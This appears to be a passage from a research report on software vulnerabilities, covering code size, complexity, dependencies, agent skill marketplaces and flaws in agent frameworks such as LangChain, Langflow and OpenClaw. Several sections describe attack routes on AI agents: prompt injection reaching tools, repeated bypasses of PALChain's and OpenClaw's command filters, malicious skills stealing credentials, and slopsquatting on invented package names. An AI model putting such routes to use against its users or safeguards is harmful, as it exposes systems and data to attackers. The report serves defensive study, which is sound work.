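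This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few packages account for a large share of the vulnerabilities. It forms a roughly straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales, but the slope is not b, because the chart arranges vulnerabilities by package, not code size. The kernel and the browsers are very large, but they are also among the programs most heavily used and searched for vulnerabilities.

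Code can even grow over time while its vulnerabilities decrease. *Security of Open Source Web Applications*, by Walden, Doyle and colleagues, followed fourteen PHP web applications, including WordPress and the software behind Wikipedia, from summer 2006 to summer 2008, using a commercial scanner on one revision from each week. The combined code grew from 872,319 to 1,404,178 lines, while the scanner's findings fell from 7,750 to 4,628, or from 8.88 to 3.30 per thousand lines.

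But density rose in eight of the fourteen PHP applications, so most of them did not become safer. The combined figure depends mostly on the projects with the most findings, such as a photo organiser whose density fell from 121.4 to 60.9 findings per thousand lines.

In the email program Squirrelmail, one change to input handling affected the number of findings more than thousands of extra lines of code did. Its developers rewrote how it handled all incoming data, and the number of findings dropped sharply in a single revision. After one more fix, the number stayed the same while the program kept growing.

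These were scanner findings too, and some were false alarms. A project's number of publicly reported vulnerabilities correlated with its popularity (rank correlation of 0.53) but not with its density of scanner findings.

### Why size confuses the evidence on complexity

Security engineers often say that complexity is the enemy of security. The usual measure is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code. Each "if" or loop adds a path, so programmers have more cases to think through and testers have more to try.

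Longer files tend to have more branches and more places for a flaw, so complexity and vulnerabilities would rise together even if branching did no harm. A fair test has to compare code of similar size, include size as a separate variable in the statistical model, or use measures that don't automatically grow with length.

In one of the largest studies, *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, Shin, Meneely and colleagues examined Firefox and the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, each with more than two million lines of code. They calculated 28 metrics for each file, covering its complexity, how much developers had changed it, and who had worked on it. In both projects, 24 of the 28 metrics differed between vulnerable files and other files in the direction the researchers had predicted.

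Models that combined the three kinds of metric found over 80% of the vulnerable files and wrongly flagged fewer than 25% of the others. Because fewer than 1.4% of the files were vulnerable, even these rates could produce mostly false alarms. In a program of 10,000 files with 140 vulnerable ones, a model with rates of exactly 80% and 25% would find 112 of the vulnerable files and wrongly flag 2,465 others, so only about one flagged file in 23 would contain a known vulnerability.

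When Shin and colleagues accounted for file length, models that used complexity alone were much less useful. In Firefox, these models selected 22% to 34% of the files, but those files contained 74% to 85% of the code, so the models had mostly found the long files. Compared with choosing files at random, they reduced the lines to inspect by 7% at best and increased them by 3% at worst. Models based on code changes or on developers reduced the lines to inspect by 16% to 42%, so they contained information that length alone did not.

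Walden and colleagues accounted for program size by using vulnerability density, the number of vulnerabilities relative to the amount of code. Across all the applications, the correlations were small, at best 0.31. Within single projects they were often strong, but some were positive and others negative. The correlation between density and average complexity was 0.88 for the email program Roundcube and −0.96 for the bug tracker Mantis, where higher complexity was associated with lower vulnerability density.

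Dividing by size can also mislead. If b is below 1, density falls as programs grow, so anything that increases with size will seem to make code safer. Walden and colleagues found that applications with higher total complexity, summed over all their functions, tended to have lower density. This is probably because large applications have high totals and, in this sample, lower densities, rather than because adding branches prevented flaws.

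Some evidence linking complexity to vulnerabilities holds up after a rough adjustment for size. Blessing and colleagues calculated average complexity and CVEs per thousand lines added for four systems, including NSS, Mozilla's encryption library, and Wireshark, a program for examining network traffic.

| System | Average complexity | CVEs per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6.5 | 1.19 |
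| Mozilla NSS | 4.7 | 0.45 |
| Ubuntu Linux | 4.3 | 0.40 |
| Wireshark | 2.9 | 0.29 |

The order is the same in both columns, and neither measure automatically grows with program length. But there are only four systems, and the top two are encryption libraries, which serve a different purpose from the others and attract more attention from security researchers. Complexity may well cause vulnerabilities, but these studies support this much less strongly than the popular saying suggests.

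### Code that changes often

Frequent change seems to be a somewhat better warning sign than complexity. In *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams compared the compiled program files of Windows Vista. Vista had more than 40 million lines of code, and 66 of its vulnerabilities had been publicly listed by April 2009. The number of edits to a file had the highest rank correlation with its number of vulnerabilities, at 0.292. Total lines of code came next at 0.281, and the correlation for total complexity was 0.276.

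All of these correlations are small, and they differ too little to rank the causes. Files that many former employees had worked on also tended to have more vulnerabilities, with a correlation of 0.270. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that knowledge of how the code works is lost when engineers leave.

Even the best of their prediction models found only about one vulnerable file in five, although up to about two-thirds of the files a model flagged were vulnerable. A different model, based on which other program files each file used, found two in five, probably because these connections show what the code does. Files that communicate with the internet, for example, use some of the same components and face similar attacks. For the help desk, the mail connector's short length may therefore matter less than the fact that it reads messages from strangers.

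Change and age were also the strongest single factors in a comparison of whole applications. *Large-Scale Empirical Study of Important Features Indicative of Discovered Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues, 2019) examined 34 features of 780 open-source applications with a total of 6,498 vulnerabilities. Only the number of recorded code changes and the application's age had a correlation above 0.3 with the number of CVEs, while size, complexity and the other features had weaker correlations.

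Two content management systems show the effect of age. Opencms-core had more known vulnerabilities than SiberianCMS, although it had 0.78 million lines of code and SiberianCMS had 1.86 million. Opencms-core had been public for 2,331 days, against 601 for SiberianCMS, so people had had nearly four times as long to find its flaws. Zhang and colleagues included only applications with at least one CVE, so their results don't show how those applications differ from the many that have none.

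### Whether code gets safer with age

An old program has had more time to accumulate CVEs, but each fix removes a flaw. The number of flaws left falls only if people find and fix old ones faster than developers add new ones.

Ozment and Schechter tested this by tracing 140 vulnerabilities, reported over seven and a half years, to the OpenBSD version in which each first appeared. They called code "foundational" if it had not changed since the first version they studied, released in May 1998. By 2005, 61% of the lines were still foundational, and 62% of the reported vulnerabilities had already been in that first version. So the old code's share of the vulnerabilities was about the same as its share of the lines.

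Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. It took at least 2.6 years for half of them to be reported. The fall may mean that fewer flaws were left to find, or that fewer people were looking. Ozment and Schechter had no record of how much searching took place.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. They measured vulnerability density separately for each whole release and for the code new to that release. The overall density fell in both programs, but the density in new code fluctuated without clear improvement. The programs seem to have become safer because people repaired inherited code, not because developers learned to write better code.

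When Shi and colleagues compared Firefox and OpenBSD at the same age, Firefox had almost ten times the vulnerability density. They point out that Firefox is more widely used, so more people have reason to look for vulnerabilities in it.

The latest releases in any study of this kind look better than they are, because nobody has had time to find all their flaws. In 2026, Mozilla's AI system found bugs that were 15 and 20 years old, which suggests that flaws can go unnoticed for many years. Some of Firefox's apparent improvement up to 2020 probably reflected the limits of the tools people had for finding flaws.

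The evidence from Debian is less encouraging. Alexopoulos and colleagues followed one release for more than four years, and the number of vulnerabilities reported each quarter tended to rise. They also found that when version 7 of the PHP language replaced version 5, reports against the old version rose from about 4 a quarter to about 10. Of 93 vulnerabilities that affected version 7 over almost two years, 78 had also been in version 5. The new release had apparently drawn attention to flaws in the old code.

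These results are compatible because more searching can raise the number of reports even while repairs reduce the number of flaws, as happened at Mozilla. Alexopoulos and colleagues show that surviving for years without a reported flaw is weak evidence of safety, but not that old code was getting worse.

### Languages that prevent memory errors

The programming language also affects which kinds of flaws are possible. In C and C++, a programmer can accidentally let the program read or write outside the memory set aside for a piece of data, and attackers can often use such errors to take control of a machine. Memory-safe languages, such as Python, Java and Rust, prevent most of these errors.

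In the eight C and C++ encryption libraries that Blessing and colleagues studied, 37.2% of the vulnerabilities came from mistakes in managing memory or similar resources, and only 27.2% concerned the cryptography. A memory-safe language might therefore have prevented up to about a third of the vulnerabilities, although this is inferred from their types and was not tested by rewriting the libraries. Shi and colleagues found that buffer overflows, memory errors in which data runs past the end of its allotted space, were by far the most common type of vulnerability in Firefox.

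Many other mistakes are still possible in a memory-safe language. The scanner found no buffer overflows in the fourteen PHP applications, but it found thousands of places where an attacker might insert database commands or run a script in another user's browser. Many of the warnings in the Python packages concerned code that might let an attacker run commands. Memory-safe languages also often rely on components written in C, and Walden and colleagues note that PHP's own interpreter can have buffer overflows even though the applications written in PHP do not.

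### What this predicts for an AI layer

Suppose the shop's old help desk has 50,000 lines and 20 vulnerabilities, and the developers write another 5,000 lines for the agent. The model predicts two more vulnerabilities if b is 1 and about one and a half if b is 0.75. Counting the agent framework and its dependencies would raise the prediction a lot, although the help desk may never run most of that code.

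This estimate assumes the new code is average for the help desk, which it probably isn't. It is young, its developers will keep changing it as models and customers' needs change, and it handles text from strangers. The studies of conventional software suggest that such a layer will have more than its share of the vulnerabilities, but projects differ too much for the studies to give a reliable multiplier.

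The public record for AI scaffolding should also follow a recognisable pattern if it behaves like other software:

- A new framework will have few CVEs at first, and many more once it becomes popular and people start to search it.
- A small number of widely used frameworks will account for a large share of the reports.
- Density will stay high for as long as developers keep replacing old code with new code, because repairs improve only the code that remains.
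- Python frameworks will have many flaws that let attackers insert commands or reach the wrong files, and few memory errors except in components written in C or C++.

Complexity scores will probably miss some of the most serious problems. The refund wrapper is fifty lines long and has few branches, so a model based on complexity would rank it among the safest files in the program, even though an error there could let a stranger take the shop's money.

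None of these predictions depends on whether the software uses a language model. A fair test of whether AI scaffolding is unusually vulnerable would compare it with conventional packages in the same programming language that have a similar size, age, rate of change and number of users. If both groups had about the same vulnerability density, the extra vulnerabilities would be what we normally expect from adding new internet-facing code. If the density were clearly higher in the AI packages, the difference would have to come from something about building software around a model.

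However, line counts can't measure how easily an attacker can steer the model. The shop's provider could replace the model with one that is easier or harder to steer without changing the help desk's code.

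## Do more dependencies mean more exploitable flaws?

Most of the help desk's AI layer would be third-party code, from the agent framework and its dependencies. The risk this code adds depends on how many of its flaws an attacker can reach through the help desk.

### How a flaw travels

A direct dependency is a package the developers chose themselves, such as the one that extracts text from PDF receipts. Suppose that package relies on an image decoder, and the decoder relies on a compression library. Installing the package also installs these two, which are called transitive dependencies. If the compression library contains a memory error, a stranger might be able to attack the help desk by emailing a specially built PDF.

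The fix has to travel the same way, and an old decoder may not work with the corrected library.

Sometimes an attacker plants the flaw deliberately. *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* (Tatschner, Heinl and colleagues, 2025) recounts how someone gradually earned the trust of the xz project, which makes a widely used compression library, gained maintainer access, and hid a backdoor among the project's test files. Unlike an accidental flaw, planted code can run when a developer installs the package or when the program loads it, without the program having to call a particular function.

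Much of the research on how flaws spread concerns npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. *Small World with High Risks* (2019) concludes that vulnerable or malicious code in one npm package may affect thousands of others, and that one compromised maintainer account could do enormous damage. *Demystifying the Vulnerability Propagation and Its Evolution via Dependency Trees* (2022), which worked out more than 10 million npm dependency trees, traces part of this spread to npm usually installing the newest version that a package's requirements allow. A flaw in the latest release therefore spreads much more readily than one in an old release, though the same rule should also help fixes spread.

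### The chance of at least one flawed package

Let p be the probability that any one package is flawed, and n the number of packages. If flaws occur independently, the probability that every package is sound is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one flawed package is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table below uses a p of 1%, except in the last column. That column assumes the program can run the flawed code in one case out of ten, which lowers p to 0.1%.

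| Packages | At least one flawed | At least one flawed and reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 18.1% |

Independence means that a flaw in one package doesn't change the chance of a flaw in the others. Real dependency trees violate this assumption, so the estimated chance of at least one flaw can be too low or too high. Suppose 49 of the 50 packages have no flaws and the last has a 50% chance of one. The average p is still 1%, but the chance of at least one flaw is 50%, not 39.5%. Now suppose all 50 packages contain a copy of the same parser, which has a 1% chance of being flawed. The chance of at least one flaw is then only 1%, but a flaw in the parser would affect all 50 packages. The expected number of flawed packages is 0.5 in every case, so that estimate holds even without independence, while the estimated chance of at least one flaw does not.

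Data from 1,244 Java projects suggest that the formula can overstate the risk. *Software Reuse Cuts Both Ways* (Gkortzis, Feitosa and Spinellis, 2021) found that 24.9% of the projects' dependencies had at least one publicly disclosed flaw. The median project had eight dependencies, which by the formula would give it a 90% chance of including a flawed one, but only 65% of the projects did. Some of the gap arises because half the projects had eight dependencies or fewer, but flaws also seem to cluster in packages that tend to appear together.

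### Why reuse can raise the count and lower the density

Two studies by the same team are often cited on opposite sides of this question. In *A Double-Edged Sword?* (2019), Gkortzis, Feitosa and Spinellis ran a security scanner on 301 Java projects and separated the warnings in each project's own code from those in its dependencies. Projects with a larger share of reused code had a slightly lower density of warnings (correlation −0.18). In the team's 2021 study of 1,244 projects, those with more dependencies had more disclosed flaws (standardised coefficient 0.62) and more scanner warnings (0.77).

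The totals from both studies show how the two findings can hold together.

| Study and code | Lines | Warnings | Warnings per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, own code | 8.1 million | 16,700 | 2.07 |
| 2019, reused code | 35.3 million | 51,744 | 1.47 |
| 2021, own code | 69.4 million | 212,873 | 3.07 |
| 2021, reused code | 246.6 million | 615,442 | 2.50 |

Reused code has fewer warnings per line than a project's own code, but it contributes about three-quarters of all warnings because there is so much of it. For example, a project might have 10,000 lines of its own code with 20 warnings, or 2 per thousand lines. If its developers add a library of 40,000 lines with 60 warnings, or 1.5 per thousand, the project then has four times as many warnings, but their density falls 20%, to 1.6 per thousand. Sound code around a flaw doesn't make the flaw harder to exploit, so the number of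 flaws is a better guide to risk than their density, provided it includes only flaws that an attacker can reach.

Both findings are weaker than they look. The link between reuse and lower density did not reappear in the larger study, where the coefficient was −0.02 and not statistically significant. The link between dependencies and disclosed flaws is partly a result of the counting method, because the researchers counted only disclosed flaws that came through dependencies, so a project without dependencies would score zero. When they modelled scanner warnings using several factors at once, code size had a coefficient of 0.79 and the number of dependencies only 0.12, so dependencies seem to add warnings mainly by adding code.

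The warnings are also uncertain. In the 2021 study, the researchers checked 13 of them by hand, judged six to be real and three to be false alarms, and left four undecided.

### How much of the flawed code can a program run?

The largest measurement of reachability comes from Maven, the main system for sharing Java packages. In *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023) examined about 3 million package versions released over a year. For each version, they listed all its dependencies and built a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. They then looked for a path from the package's own code to a function that a security patch had changed.

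About 40% of the package versions had a known flaw in their dependencies, and about a third of those had one in a direct dependency. Only 1.2% of the affected versions, about 14,000, had a path to the vulnerable code. If the same share applied to the 200-package help desk, it would have an 86.6% chance of including a flawed package but roughly a 1% chance of having a path to the vulnerable code, far below the 18.1% in the table.

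The share of package versions that could reach a flaw in their dependencies varied greatly. A flaw in the networking package netty-codec-http was in the dependencies of 142,177 package versions, but only 90 could reach it. A flaw in the XML library dom4j was in the dependencies of 47,820, and 1,438 could reach it. Ranking the two by how widely they are installed would put the netty-codec-http flaw first, even though more package versions could reach the dom4j flaw.

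Most reachable flaws were also within a few levels of the top of the dependency tree. Searching only direct dependencies found 56% of the package versions that could reach vulnerable code, and searching three levels down found 94%. Those with trees at least six levels deep had a median of 147 dependencies, so the 200 packages in the example are plausible for a large application.

The 1.2% figure may be too low for a help desk. Many Maven packages are libraries that use only a small part of what they install, and the method could trace only flaws whose patches the researchers had found. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) examined 12 popular projects in Go, whose official vulnerability database lists the affected functions. Reachability analysis cut their 121 reported vulnerabilities to 31, or about one in four. The first study counts package versions while the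 second counts reported vulnerabilities, but given both results, the one-in-ten assumption seems a reasonable middle value for an unknown program.

A reachable flaw may still not be exploitable. *SCARVA* (2026), a study that uses AI agents to assess inherited flaws, gives the example of the database MongoDB, which includes a vulnerable version of the Brotli compression code. A path to that code exists, but MongoDB's default settings never select it, which a call graph can't show. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents judge such cases, adds that call graphs are difficult to build without missing real paths or including impossible ones.

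Agents complicate the analysis further. If the shop's agent can only search customers and issue refunds, an engineer can trace what those two wrappers call. If the agent can also write and run Python, it can call any function in any installed package, so a call graph made in advance would rule out almost none of them. But an attacker who could get the agent to run their code would seldom need a flawed package, except perhaps to break out of a sandbox.

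### What AI frameworks bring with them

Published dependency counts for particular agent frameworks are scarce, and they would go out of date quickly because the number changes with the version and the optional features developers install. A team can count its own dependencies by installing the framework in an empty environment and listing every package installed with it.

The wider dependency structure is better documented. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) mapped 13,486 open-source components used to build and run language models, connected by 28,704 dependency links. Most of the dependency trees are small, and 72% have fewer than five components, but a few very large ones contain 78% of all the components. The five most connected components average 1,207 dependents each. A flaw in transformers, a popular library for running models, could directly or indirectly affect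 more than 1,300 other packages.

Flaws in different agents are not independent when the agents share dependencies. Two companies that build quite different agents may both depend on the transformers library, so a flaw in it could make both vulnerable on the same day. The flaws may also be somewhat worse than usual. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found that vulnerabilities in LLM repositories' dependencies tend to have higher severity ratings than those across the Python ecosystem.

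Wang and colleagues looked at the AI projects' own code. They removed irrelevant and poorly documented cases from 597 candidates, which left 529 vulnerabilities in 75 projects, reported between January 2023 and October 2024.

| Part of the AI stack | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, agent frameworks and other software close to the user | 266 | 50.3% |
| Software for training, running and monitoring models | 226 | 42.7% |
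| Data indexing and storage | 37 | 7.0% |

Applications and front ends account for 210 of the 266 in the first row, and frameworks that chain model calls account for 33. These numbers don't show which type of software is safest, because Wang and colleagues did not adjust for code size or for how hard people had searched for flaws.

The record resembles that of conventional software. Four projects account for a third of the 529 vulnerabilities, and about half of all the flaws let attackers access files they shouldn't or inject commands, scripts or queries. Only 28, about one in twenty, fall into the category for software that doesn't adequately check a model's output. Most of the flaws a developer inherits from an AI package are therefore probably familiar programming mistakes.

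Only 300 of the vulnerabilities had a fix available, so even daily package updates could not patch the rest. Wang and colleagues judged 8% of the fixes ineffective, and 34 vulnerabilities recurred.

### Agent skills

Developers can also extend an agent with a skill, a folder of written instructions that may include scripts for the agent to run. Skills are effectively dependencies, and some public marketplaces accept them without a security review.

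Liu, Wang and colleagues (*Agent Skills in the Wild*, 2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and analysed the 31,132 that remained after they removed duplicates, very short files and deleted projects. Their automated system flagged 26.1% of these. Nearly half of the flagged skills, 12.8% of the total, had only low-severity problems, such as not specifying which version of a package to install. Another 8.1% had medium-severity problems, and 5.2% had patterns the researchers considered likely signs of malice, such as disguised code or code that collects passwords.

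The system flagged 40.6% of skills with scripts and 24.2% of those without. The odds ratio is 2.12, which the paper also describes as skills with scripts being 2.12 times "more likely" to be vulnerable, though they were flagged only about 1.7 times as often. The system also flagged 47.9% of skills with five or more external dependencies, against 36.8% of those with fewer. Both differences may come partly from the method, since a scanner that looks for suspicious code has more to examine in a skill that contains scripts.

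Two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. Judged against their labels, 86.7% of the system's flags were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. But the researchers counted bad practices as vulnerabilities even if attackers might never be able to exploit them. Liu and colleagues also ran 25 skills that the system had flagged with high confidence, and 72% behaved in an exploitable way. That sample was small and included only high-confidence flags, so it can't give a rate for all flagged skills.

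Other scanners would give different totals. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports similar disagreement among the three scanners used by ClawHub, a public registry of skills, and attributes it to differences in what each tool inspects. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), human reviewers could not agree on 121 of the 359 flagged skills they examined. They judged 131 of the others malicious, 80 to be security-testing tools with legitimate uses, and 27 harmless.

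Some skills are malicious from the start, unlike a hijacked package, which becomes harmful after people have come to rely on it. *Technical Report* (2026), a survey of threats to skill marketplaces, manually confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, including some that installed malware or stole data. Liu and colleagues describe a cloud-backup skill with 2,847 downloads that collected access keys and login details and sent them to an outside server.

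Many public vulnerability reports for ordinary packages already concern intentional attacks. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz, 2025) analysed 31,267 reports up to January 2025. Malicious packages accounted for 49% of those for npm and 14% of those for PyPI, the main Python registry. A malicious package can do harm even if the program never calls it, because its code may run on installation. But most programs never install these packages, so an attacker first has to get someone to choose one.

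### Package names that models invent

Coding models can lead developers to install malicious packages. When asked to write a program, a model sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. Installing it usually fails, but if an attacker has registered the invented name, the developer's computer downloads whatever the attacker uploaded. Security researchers call registering these invented names slopsquatting.

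*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gave about 40,000 programming requests to each of five models in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models named did not exist, depending on the model. An earlier study with the same requests found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones in 2024. The open model in the new test did about as well as the commercial ones, but the lowest rate has hardly changed since 2024.

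All five models invented the same 104 names, so a malicious package registered under one of them could reach users of several companies' products. Attackers have not yet taken much advantage of this. Within about six months, packages were registered under 25 of 2,282 invented names. One of the 25 had contained malware, two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the other 22. Some may belong to researchers or defenders who reserved the names to keep attackers out. The models also recommended at least 23 names previously used for malware that the registries had since removed.

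These results are for models answering without looking anything up. A coding agent could check the registry before installing a package, but this would only catch names that nobody has registered, and the dangerous packages are registered. To catch those, the agent would also need to check who published the package, how long ago, and whether anyone else uses it.

### Is it safer to write the code again?

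Defenders of dependencies usually argue that writing the same code in-house would be worse. Specialists who have maintained a PDF reader for ten years have probably made a better one than the shop's developers would in a week. Tatschner and colleagues make this case most strongly for security functions such as encryption, where sharing a library pools effort and avoids repeating old mistakes.

The density figures above compare equal amounts of code, but a library usually does far more than one program needs, so they don't settle the question. Suppose the shop can either install a 40,000-line library or write 1,000 lines that do only what it requires. At the densities in the 2019 study, the library would have about 59 warnings and the new code about two. If every warning were a real flaw and the help desk could reach all of the new code, the library would be the better choice only if the help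 desk could reach less than 3.5% of the library's flaws. The Maven results suggest that the share is often that low, but the Go results suggest that it is often higher.

The answer also depends on how hard the task is. If the shop's developers are new to parsing PDFs and make ten mistakes per thousand lines, the library is safer as long as the help desk can reach less than about 17% of the library's flaws. Few teams should write their own encryption or file parsers. But any competent developer can write and check the fifty-line refund wrapper, and a framework installed only to make that one call would add far more code than it saved.

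The defence applies only to libraries that someone maintains, and a library's popularity is a poor sign that anyone does. In the 2021 study, Gkortzis and colleagues found no significant relationship between how many projects used a dependency and how many disclosed flaws it had. Tatschner and colleagues note that Bash, a basic component of most Linux systems, has had only two authors in its code repository. Even a good maintainer can't make users install a fix. About 300,000 servers were vulnerable to Heartbleed when its discoverers announced it in 2014, and about 200,000 still were six years later.

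## What flaws have been found in agent frameworks and tool wrappers?

The shop would probably build its help desk on an agent framework and inherit any flaws in it. The security firm Expel tracks more than 1,250 CVEs in AI products from 50 vendors, including LangChain and several other frameworks the shop might choose. Most of the flaws researchers have examined are familiar programming mistakes, which a patch can fix. A smaller number depend on what a model writes, and developers have had more trouble fixing those.

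### Three recurring mistakes

One common mistake is loading saved data unsafely. The help-desk agent saves its state as short pieces of text, but some programs save whole Python objects in a format called pickle, which includes instructions for rebuilding them. Loading a pickle file runs those instructions, so anyone who can alter the file can run code on the machine. LeRobot, a robotics library from the AI company Hugging Face, accepted pickled data over a network without requiring a login. Expel also lists a flaw in how LangChain saves and loads objects, which attackers could use to steal secrets. Developers can usually avoid this mistake by choosing a format that holds only data.

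A tool wrapper can also pass the model's text to a program that executes it, such as a database, a command shell or a Python interpreter. LangChain's PALChain component answered logic and arithmetic questions by running Python code that the model wrote. In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues describe how researchers showed that an attacker could use PALChain to run system commands. The developers banned certain functions, researchers bypassed the ban, the developers extended it, and researchers bypassed it again. One developer eventually conceded that a list of banned code could never guarantee safety. The team moved PALChain to a separate package for experimental work.

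The remaining mistake is a missing access check, where a program doesn't confirm who is making a request or what that person may do. Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, has had several flaws of this kind. One version ran Python code for anyone who could connect to it. A later version checked that a user had logged in, but not that the user owned the workflow they asked to run.

Missing checks are especially dangerous in agent builders because running code is a normal feature. Flowise, a similar visual tool, can start a local MCP server from settings that a user enters. Because of two flaws, Flowise passed those settings to a code interpreter or a command shell unchecked. It also left its login off by default, so an attacker on the same network could often use the feature directly.

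### Four collections of flaws

Shen and colleagues searched the CVE catalogue, the projects' own advisories and public bug reports for flaws in the 50 agent applications with the most stars on GitHub, and found 221. An abstract of *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* gives 15 root causes for these flaws, but the full paper gives 16 and lists them all in a table.

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched a year of GitHub advisories for words such as "llm", "langchain" and "mcp". Their 295 results include 35 advisories for packages that have little to do with language models.

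In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) started with 230 components listed on huntr, which pays people to find flaws in AI software. They read 2,888 vulnerability reports and kept the 205 in which a language model was the attacker's entry point, a step in the attack, or its target.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) analyzes all 470 advisories filed in eleven weeks against OpenClaw, a personal agent.

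| Study | Source | Selection | Flaws | Share involving a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | CVE catalogue, advisories, bug reports | 50 popular agent applications | 221 | 82 (37%) |
| Shifat and colleagues | GitHub advisories, January 2025 to January 2026 | Keyword search | 295 | 18 of 100 sampled involve prompt injection |
| Ma and colleagues | Three vulnerability databases | 230 AI components, each report read by hand | 2,888 | 205 (7%) |
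| Suwansathit and colleagues | OpenClaw advisories, January to April 2026 | One product | 470 | 11 (2%) are in the text the model reads |

Any web programmer would recognize the most common types of flaw. Shen and colleagues counted 48 flaws that let attackers inject code, 39 that let them reach files outside the permitted folder, and 35 in logins or permissions. Code injection was also the most frequent type in the collections of Shifat and Ma.

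Shifat and colleagues found no new class of coding weakness specific to language models, partly because people label advisories using the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of software weaknesses. A new kind of flaw would probably get the nearest existing label. The labels also omit how an attack reaches the faulty code. When the team relabelled 100 advisories using a list of AI risks, 37 needed more than one label. Two advisories about MCP software both describe an attacker's prompt influencing a tool's input, which the tool then passes to a command.

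The studies disagree about how common unsafe loading is. It accounts for 3 of Shen's 221 flaws and 19 of Ma's 205, and it appears 22 times in Shifat's 295 advisories. Shen's count may be low because Shen and colleagues left out software that runs models on local hardware. *Security in the Wild*, a smaller study by Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu, compared advisories for that kind of software with advisories for applications built around a model. All five flaws labelled as unsafe loading were in the software that runs models locally.

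The software that runs models also had all the memory errors, as expected, since much of it is written in C or C++. The applications mostly had web flaws, such as letting an attacker choose an address for them to fetch.

### Flaws that need a model

Shen's 37% consists of the 82 flaws that an attacker can exploit only through the prompts, the model or the retrieval system. Twelve of them are in retrieval. In one, a LangChain component followed every address in a website's list of pages, so an attacker who controlled the list could make the component fetch pages from a company's internal network. An ordinary web crawler could have the same bug.

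A narrower count, of only the flaws where a tool, parser or web browser mishandles the model's output, finds 62, or 28% of the total. In 52 of them, the application passes the output to a tool without proper checks. The help desk's customer-search wrapper would belong in this group if it pasted the model's text into a database query.

The much lower figures from Ma and Suwansathit are consistent with this. Ma's 230 components include web servers and data-science libraries that people often use without a language model. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted flaws by their location in the program, so a faulty command filter counts as a filter problem even if the attack passes through the model. For agent applications, about three in ten is a reasonable estimate, although it is based on one set of popular projects.

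Flaws that depend on the model's output are harder to fix. Developers tried to fix 159 of Shen's 221 flaws, and 43 remained exploitable afterwards. In 24 of those 43, model output went straight to a tool. At least 46% of the flaws of that type survived an attempted fix, compared with about 11% of all the others.

The developers' comments help explain the difference. MetaGPT, an agent that writes software, has to run code to test it, and one of its developers said there was always a trade-off between security and functionality. A Langflow developer argued that even a sandbox wouldn't be enough and that administrators should not let their clients run code at all. A patch can limit what the code can reach, but removing the feature would defeat the product's purpose.

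AI repair tools have had similar difficulty. The best one that Ma and colleagues tried correctly fixed 54 of 101 flaws, but only 8 of the 28 that involved prompt injection. Most of the failed patches either left another route of attack open or broke one of the application's intended functions. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-5.2-Codex, the model in this test, but they would still have to tell a legitimate request from a malicious one.

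### OpenClaw's 470 advisories

OpenClaw connects a model to messaging services such as Telegram and Slack, and to the files, browser and command line of its owner's computer. It took its current name on 29 January 2026 and had more than 200,000 stars on GitHub within weeks. Security researchers began filing advisories almost immediately.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, which connects the other parts and checks who may use them | 121 | 25.7% |
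| Adapters for messaging services | 119 | 25.3% |
| Filter that decides which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Code that runs tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container that isolates tools | 39 | 8.3% |
| Skills and plug-ins | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other parts | 6 | 1.3% |

More than half the advisories concern the gateway and the adapters, which decide whose messages to accept. OpenClaw had 15 adapters, each with its own code for checking senders, and a recurring mistake was to identify a sender by details that the sender could change. At the help desk, this would be like approving refunds for anyone whose display name was "Manager".

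The many advisories about the command filter also came from one bad assumption, that a command could be identified by its text. The same command can be written in many ways, and researchers kept finding versions that the filter missed. Fixing these one at a time left the assumption in place.

The total also depends on whether one counts CVEs or advisories. Researchers in Berlin and Bochum, whose comparison of agents is described below, counted just over 100 CVEs for OpenClaw in May 2026. A month earlier, it had more than four times as many advisories. Flaws can also be more serious in combination than their individual severity ratings indicate. Suwansathit and colleagues found three flaws, none rated critical, that together let an attacker without a login run code on the owner's computer.

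A coordinated audit of OpenClaw produced 73 advisories by mid-February. Another 150 followed in the next 12 days, and 247 more came in March and the first half of April. OpenClaw was changing quickly, but the increase was probably due more to the number of people examining it than to any decline in the quality of its code.

### IBM's tests of proprietary agents

Commercial agents might be safer than a young open-source project, because companies usually have coding standards and formal security reviews. In 2025, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research tried to break into two proprietary agents as an attacker would. They describe the tests in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026).

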